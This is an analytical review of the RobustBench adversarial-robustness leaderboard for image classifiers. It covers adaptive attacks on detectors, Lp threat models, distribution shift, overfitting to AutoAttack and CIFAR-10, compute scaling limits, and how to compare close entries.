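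Their measure leaves out false alarms, however. A detector that rejected every image would miss nothing, so every attack's success rate would be 0%. Lorenz and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms. If they tested equal numbers of altered and normal images, these scores imply that the detector rejected about 8% of normal images in the AutoAttack test, a much larger loss than the 1.1 points of clean accuracy that separate the top entry from the undefended network. In the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner tests, it would have done little better than guessing, rejecting 42% and 56% of normal images, about the same as its rates for altered ones.

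They also tested only normally trained networks, not the robust ones that RobustBench ranks. Attacks that minimize the change to the input would need larger changes to fool a robust network, and these would probably be easier to detect.

A more serious problem is that none of the attacks tried to avoid the detector. Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying only attackers who are unaware of the defense. "The Odds are Odd", one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, shows what can happen when the attacker knows about the defense. This detector adds random noise to an image and checks how much the network's scores change, on the assumption that adversarial examples are less stable than normal images. The paper claimed that it detects 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255.

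Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce images with unusual scores. PGD makes the network far too confident in the wrong answer, while Carlini-Wagner stops so close to the boundary between categories that a little noise changes the answer. They therefore altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of a normal image from another category. The detector caught only 17% of the altered images, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When they also averaged over the random noise during the search, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejected normal images.

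The Fourier detector looks for a different signal, so this result does not prove that it would fail in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues also thought matching scores would probably not work against an adversarially trained network, and left open how well the detector would do with one. But a detector can recognize the output of standard attacks and still miss other adversarial examples within the same budget. AutoAttack's examples are also easy to recognize, but that doesn't make the classifier's answers on them correct.

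### The case for Lp robustness

RobustBench's maintainers do not claim that their rules describe every real attacker. Croce and colleagues call Lp robustness necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee that a model is safe to deploy. They planned to add leaderboards for other threat models once these had become widely accepted. The candidates included changes to only a few pixels, adversarial patches, combinations of several norms, and types of change absent from a model's training.

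Defenders of Lp robustness argue that it is necessary because an attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a model that fails under small changes will also fail under wider rules. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, consider this almost certain for more realistic threat models. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, likewise defend Lp robustness as a minimum requirement where security is critical. But they acknowledge that Lp threat models give the attacker too much power in one respect, by assuming complete control over the input. Someone who uploads a file has that control, but someone who puts a sticker on a sign does not, because the camera, the distance and the light all affect the pixels. The argument is therefore much stronger for uploaded images than for objects in front of a camera.

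Mangal and colleagues also defend Lp norms because they are precise. Nobody has a formula for whether two images look the same to a person. A second neural network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Gilmer and colleagues recognize the same difficulty and suggest reserving some families of image changes for testing. Lp methods can also be useful beyond pixel changes. For example, researchers can describe a rotation by a few parameters and bound those parameters.

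Researchers also study small changes for reasons unrelated to security. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search may find it. They also see robustness as a measure of how far machine vision still is from human vision. RobustBench's maintainers list other uses, such as adapting a model to new tasks and making its decisions easier to interpret. Gilmer and colleagues do not object to such work, but they suggest that researchers present defenses against small changes as contributions to machine learning instead of security.

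### Robustness to other kinds of change

Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed Lp perturbations as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018, it seemed to Gilmer and colleagues that the solutions did not. Later measurements are more mixed.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet categories and tested them with six attacks not used in training. These included elastic warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, and artificial fog and snow that an attacker had optimized. For each attack, they scored a network's accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy that training against that attack could achieve. The average score over the six attacks was 14.0 for an ordinary network and 42.3 for one trained on L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, RobustBench's limit for ImageNet. Increasing the training limit to 32/255 raised the score against L-infinity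 attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average over the six other attacks to 31.8.

The maintainers cite this paper as evidence that Lp robustness helps against unseen changes, while Kang and colleagues concluded that existing defenses offer little robustness to unforeseen attacks. The results support both statements. Moderate L-infinity training tripled the score, but to less than half of what training against each attack could achieve, and further gains in L-infinity robustness came with losses elsewhere.

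In the maintainers' software guide, Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog and no attacker. The undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, while three L-infinity robust models classified 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8% correctly. They note that adversarial training does help on average across the full set of corruptions that includes this fog. In the RobustBench paper, they also found that models with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on other shifted versions of CIFAR-10. But L-infinity robust models were worse than ordinary ones at detecting images that belonged to none of the categories they had learned.

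Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) built *MultiRobustBench*, a separate leaderboard for models that face many kinds of attack. Two team members, Vikash Sehwag and Prateek Mittal, had also worked on RobustBench. The team tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models with nine types of attack, including color shifts and small movements of pixels, at 20 strengths each. They scored each model's accuracy relative to that of a small network trained against the same attack, on a scale where that network would score 100.

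The best average score was 67.76. A model trained only on L2 changes of up to 0.5, RobustBench's own budget, came second with 65.44, so Lp training can carry over fairly well on average. But when Dai and colleagues ranked the models by their lowest score on any of the 180 attacks, the best result was 3.30, and every model did worse than random guessing on at least one attack. This is a severe test, because one very strong attack can ruin a model's score. However, the models also did poorly on average against elastic warping, where none scored above 38.48 over the 20 strengths.

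Dai and colleagues also found that larger networks did not always help here, although earlier studies had found them more robust to Lp changes. In their own training runs, networks with 18 or 34 layers generally scored higher than those with 50 or 101. They suggest the larger networks were more likely to overfit to the kind of attack used in training.

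## What does a place on the leaderboard show?

A model can rank above another on RobustBench without being the better defense. People use the word "overfitting" for several ways this might happen. Developers may build defenses that happen to suit AutoAttack, or that happen to suit CIFAR-10. The field as a whole may also drop ideas that the leaderboard cannot rank. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

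### Overfitting to the attack

Everyone who submits a model knows that it will face the four attacks in AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues worry about "overadaptation" of new defenses to AutoAttack, and they invite outsiders to contribute tailored attacks partly to prevent it. If overadaptation were common, other strong attacks would regularly find adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses on new models. MeanSparse fits that description because its apparent gain disappears under a tailored attack, although a defense can cause AutoAttack to overestimate robustness even if nobody designed it to.

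The evidence is more reassuring for plain adversarial training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained small networks with 21 methods, most of them low-compute forms of adversarial training. They attacked each network with AutoAttack and with a second attack, CR Attack, which they had helped to develop. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under the two attacks differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points for 20 of the 21 methods, and for the remaining one it was lower under AutoAttack. Weak attacks were much less reliable. One method, SSAT, had 52.40% robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 38.33% under AutoAttack. So training methods can overfit badly to a weak attack, but these results show no sign that they overfit to AutoAttack.

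Attacks can overfit as well. Researchers have usually tested new attacks on the same two defended networks, one from Madry and colleagues and one called TRADES. Madry and colleagues keep a leaderboard of attacks on their CIFAR-10 network. In 2021, the gaps between the top three attacks were 0.03 and 0.04 percentage points, or three and four images out of 10,000. Croce and colleagues saw a risk that some attacks had become tuned to these two networks, and they recommend comparing attacks on many models. This was one reason they published a collection of more than 80 trained networks.

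### Overfitting to CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 tables always use the same 10,000 test images. If developers had tuned their models to these images, the improvements would shrink or vanish on new ones. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on several variants of CIFAR-10 and found a clear positive correlation between models' robust accuracy on the original images and on the variants.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, repeated this test on a much larger scale, with 706 models. They took 187 from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves. They tested each model on four alternative collections of images, such as a newly gathered CIFAR-10 test set, and on 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and noise, at five strengths each. That makes 79 test sets per model, too many for AutoAttack, so they used MM5, an attack that is about 32 times faster and gives similar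 results. The attacker's budgets were the same as on RobustBench.

Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for L-infinity models on CIFAR-10, 20 points for L2 models on CIFAR-10, and 27 points for L-infinity models on ImageNet. The figures for four of the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models show the pattern:

| Model | Original test set | Average over shifted sets | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 70.7% | 44.4% | 63% |
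| HAT (2022) | 60.9% | 35.1% | 58% |
| TRADES (2019) | 52.6% | 31.6% | 60% |
| FBF (2020) | 43.3% | 25.3% | 58% |

Li and colleagues stress that the most robust models lose the most points. But these models also started with higher scores, and the strongest model in the table keeps a slightly larger share of its robustness than the others. Its lead over TRADES shrinks from 18 points to 13, which is still large. A drop across all models mostly means that the new images are harder, and isn't a sign of overfitting to the old ones.

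For most kinds of shift, a model's robust accuracy on the new images is close to a linear function of its robust accuracy on the old ones, with an R² above 0.9 (1 would be perfect). The fit is worse for noise, fog, changes in contrast and one collection of unusual images, and the models that depart from the line are mostly strong ones. HAT lost 46 points under one kind of noise, while the average model lost nine. A high rank is therefore a decent guide to performance on similar photographs, but a buyer who expects noisy cameras would need to test for noise.

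Li and colleagues also extended the lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the original images. They predict that it would reach only 66% on the shifted CIFAR-10 sets and 43% on the shifted ImageNet sets. These are rough estimates of what current methods could achieve, because no real model is close to 100% robust accuracy.

Synthetic training images raise a subtler version of the problem. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RobustBench* that these images resemble the test images more closely than the original training images do. Robustness improved most on the test images with the closest synthetic matches. In one of their experiments, training on about 1% of the synthetic images, chosen for their similarity to the test set, gave robustness comparable to training on all of them. A generator that produces hundreds of millions of small images will closely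 match many test images even if nobody cheats.

That experiment selected images by their similarity to the test set, using information that an honest entrant doesn't have. It therefore shows which images are useful but doesn't measure how much the full set inflates a score. The model by Wang and colleagues in the table above used synthetic images and kept most of its lead over TRADES on other test sets. Images that resemble particular test images probably explain some of the progress on the leaderboard, but not most of it.

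Lorenz and colleagues also argue that results on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures may not hold for larger ones. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, 11% of AutoAttack's changes got past their detector, compared with 4.33% at 64 by 64. For DeepFool, which makes smaller changes, the rate fell only from 53% to 48.33%. The experiment shows that resolution affects comparisons between attacks, but because these networks had no adversarial training, it doesn't show that robust models would rank differently.

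### A narrower field

It is harder to show that a leaderboard has narrowed research. The best evidence would be a promising kind of defense that researchers abandoned because they could not submit it to the leaderboard. The existing evidence is more indirect.

The entry rules exclude randomized defenses and those that run an optimization loop at test time. The leaderboard also has no column for rejected images, so it can't include detectors. Croce and colleagues concede that these restrictions can bias the leaderboard, but they decided that reliable scores mattered more than accepting every kind of defense. They mentioned a standard test for defenses that adapt at test time as a possible step toward lifting the rules.

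The evidence since then mostly supports their caution. Admitting randomized defenses to the leaderboard would require a standard test for them, but breaking one such defense, "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", took tailored attacks. The leaderboard's scope has changed little. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that it had the same four tables for Lp attacks that the maintainers had described in 2021.

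In 2021 the top entries were still variants of adversarial training with PGD, improved by extra data, early stopping and averaging the network's weights over the course of training, and that remains true. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used a ten-step PGD attack and the TRADES loss function to train the network that leads the CIFAR-10 L-infinity table (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). MeanSparse, in second place, builds on the same network.

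This could mean that the leaderboard has locked the field into one approach, or that nothing else works as well. The second explanation is more plausible because many other defenses failed under tailored attacks. There is better evidence that a single ranking hides useful differences between the models on it. A 2020 network by Pang and colleagues came 70th in *OODRobustBench* for robust accuracy on the original images. It came third when Li and colleagues averaged its results on shifted images and on six attacks that the models had not trained against. Those attacks were also fixed, and a tailored one might lower the result.

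Cost may also limit who can compete. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, which three of RobustBench's maintainers co-wrote, notes that the best models are often very large ones that industrial labs trained with big budgets. A university group with only a few graphics processors may struggle to show a good idea on the leaderboard. Lorenz and colleagues also warn that a benchmark with such strong attacks might hold back methods that would be useful in practice, though they offer no data on what work researchers have abandoned.

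### What separates two ranks

Two entries can use the same basic defense but differ in network size, training length and amount of data. Data alone can make a large difference. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reproduces the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at the time, where the same architecture from the same research group had 57.14% robust accuracy without external data and 65.87% with it. This 8.7-point gap was more than twice the gap between first and fifth place among the models without external data.

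Pan and Yao designed their benchmark to remove such differences. On CIFAR-10, every method trains the same 18-layer network for 100 passes through the data, with no external or synthetic images. They ran each method three times with different random seeds. Six methods finished within one point of each other. PGD training with weight averaging scored highest, at 50.49%, and took 7,027 seconds. A method called LIET reached 49.99% in 2,605 seconds. PGD training without weight averaging scored 44.33%, so weight averaging added about six points, more than the difference between any two of the six leading methods.

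When training was repeated with different seeds, the robust accuracy of those six methods typically had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points. For ELLE, a less stable method, the standard deviation was 25 points. A RobustBench entry is a single trained network, so a reader can't see whether its developers would get the same result again. However, Pan and Yao used much smaller networks than those at the top of RobustBench, and their results don't show how the leading entries would rank on equal terms.

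RobustBench also gives little idea of how much ordinary accuracy a defense costs. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of networks trained without any defense. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points:

| RobustBench table | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
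| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model mixes the effect of the defense with the effect of differences in architecture. The last column separates the two better, but it covers only nine or ten models on two of the tables, because nobody has published results for ordinary versions of many of the networks. Bunzel also took the ordinary models' accuracies from papers and public code instead of training the networks in the same way.

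Even so, the choice of baseline matters. Against RobustBench's own undefended CIFAR-10 network, the top entry was the better choice once an attacker altered about 1.5% of the inputs. The best ordinary model that Bunzel found has 99.50% clean accuracy, and against it the same calculation gives

(99.50 − 93.68) / (99.50 − 93.68 + 73.71) ≈ 7.3%,

if the attacker can fool the ordinary model every time. The robust model hasn't changed, but attacks would have to be almost five times as common to justify using it.

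### How high could a score go?

The top entry's 73.71% looks far from finished, but 100% may not be the right target. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness grows with scale. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using generators of varying quality. Then they fitted formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic data, one of these formulas is

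L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where L is the test loss, which combines errors on normal and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, α and β are constants that the team estimated from the training runs. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, and E remains however much anyone spends. Converted into accuracy, this limit is about 90%.

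Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. An adversarial training step in their setup takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and training the record network already took more than 10²¹ operations. The estimate is an extrapolation over almost nine orders of magnitude, from one family of networks and one training method. Better algorithms could make it obsolete, and the team's main recommendation is to look for them.

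To investigate why there might be a limit, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack, including 632 that it also gets wrong without an attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labeled the attacked versions and stated their confidence. The people chose the original label for only about 64% of the images on average, and GPT-4 for 44%. The people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

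The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. Some of these no longer showed anything clearly. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a picture labeled "horse" now looked like another animal. The assumption that allowed changes preserve the true category therefore seems to fail for a noticeable share of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

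A classifier that got every valid image right and every invalid one wrong would score 92.73%. To score higher, it would have to give labels that no longer match what people see in the picture. The highest meaningful score on this table is therefore probably a little above 90%, and the top entry is still 15 to 20 points below that. The estimate is rough, because all three people belonged to the research team and they misread some of the unaltered pictures. An attack on a different network would also make different images invalid.

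Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the test, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The adjusted score helps measure the network's distance from human performance, but it would be a poor basis for ranking. The raters looked only at images the network had got wrong, so removing any of those images can only raise its score. Each competing network would also need its own raters and end up with its own test set.

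### Comparing two entries

The top CIFAR-10 entry, for example, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 network by Wang and colleagues. The order of models can change in the column for best known accuracy. Bunzel used the AutoAttack column and names MeanSparse as the most robust model on all four tables, including the two where RobustBench ranks it second.

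Bartoldson and colleagues followed Wang and colleagues' training approach but used a larger network, more computation and 300 million synthetic images. Earlier work had used at most 50 million, a difference that the "extra data" column doesn't show. The gap of three points therefore mainly shows what more resources can achieve with an existing defense. A smaller experiment in the same paper is a fairer test because it used the same training computation as Wang and colleagues. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more images and reached 71.59%, a gain of 0.9 points from using that computation more effectively.

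A small gap between two scores may be due to chance. With 10,000 test images, a score of 73.71% has a standard error of about 0.44 points as an estimate of performance on new images of the same kind. Because models are tested on the same images, the difference between two scores can be estimated more precisely, but this requires the results for each image. Scores also vary with the training seed. If two separately trained networks are only a few tenths of a point apart, it is safest to treat them as tied and choose by clean accuracy, running cost or a test on images from the intended use.
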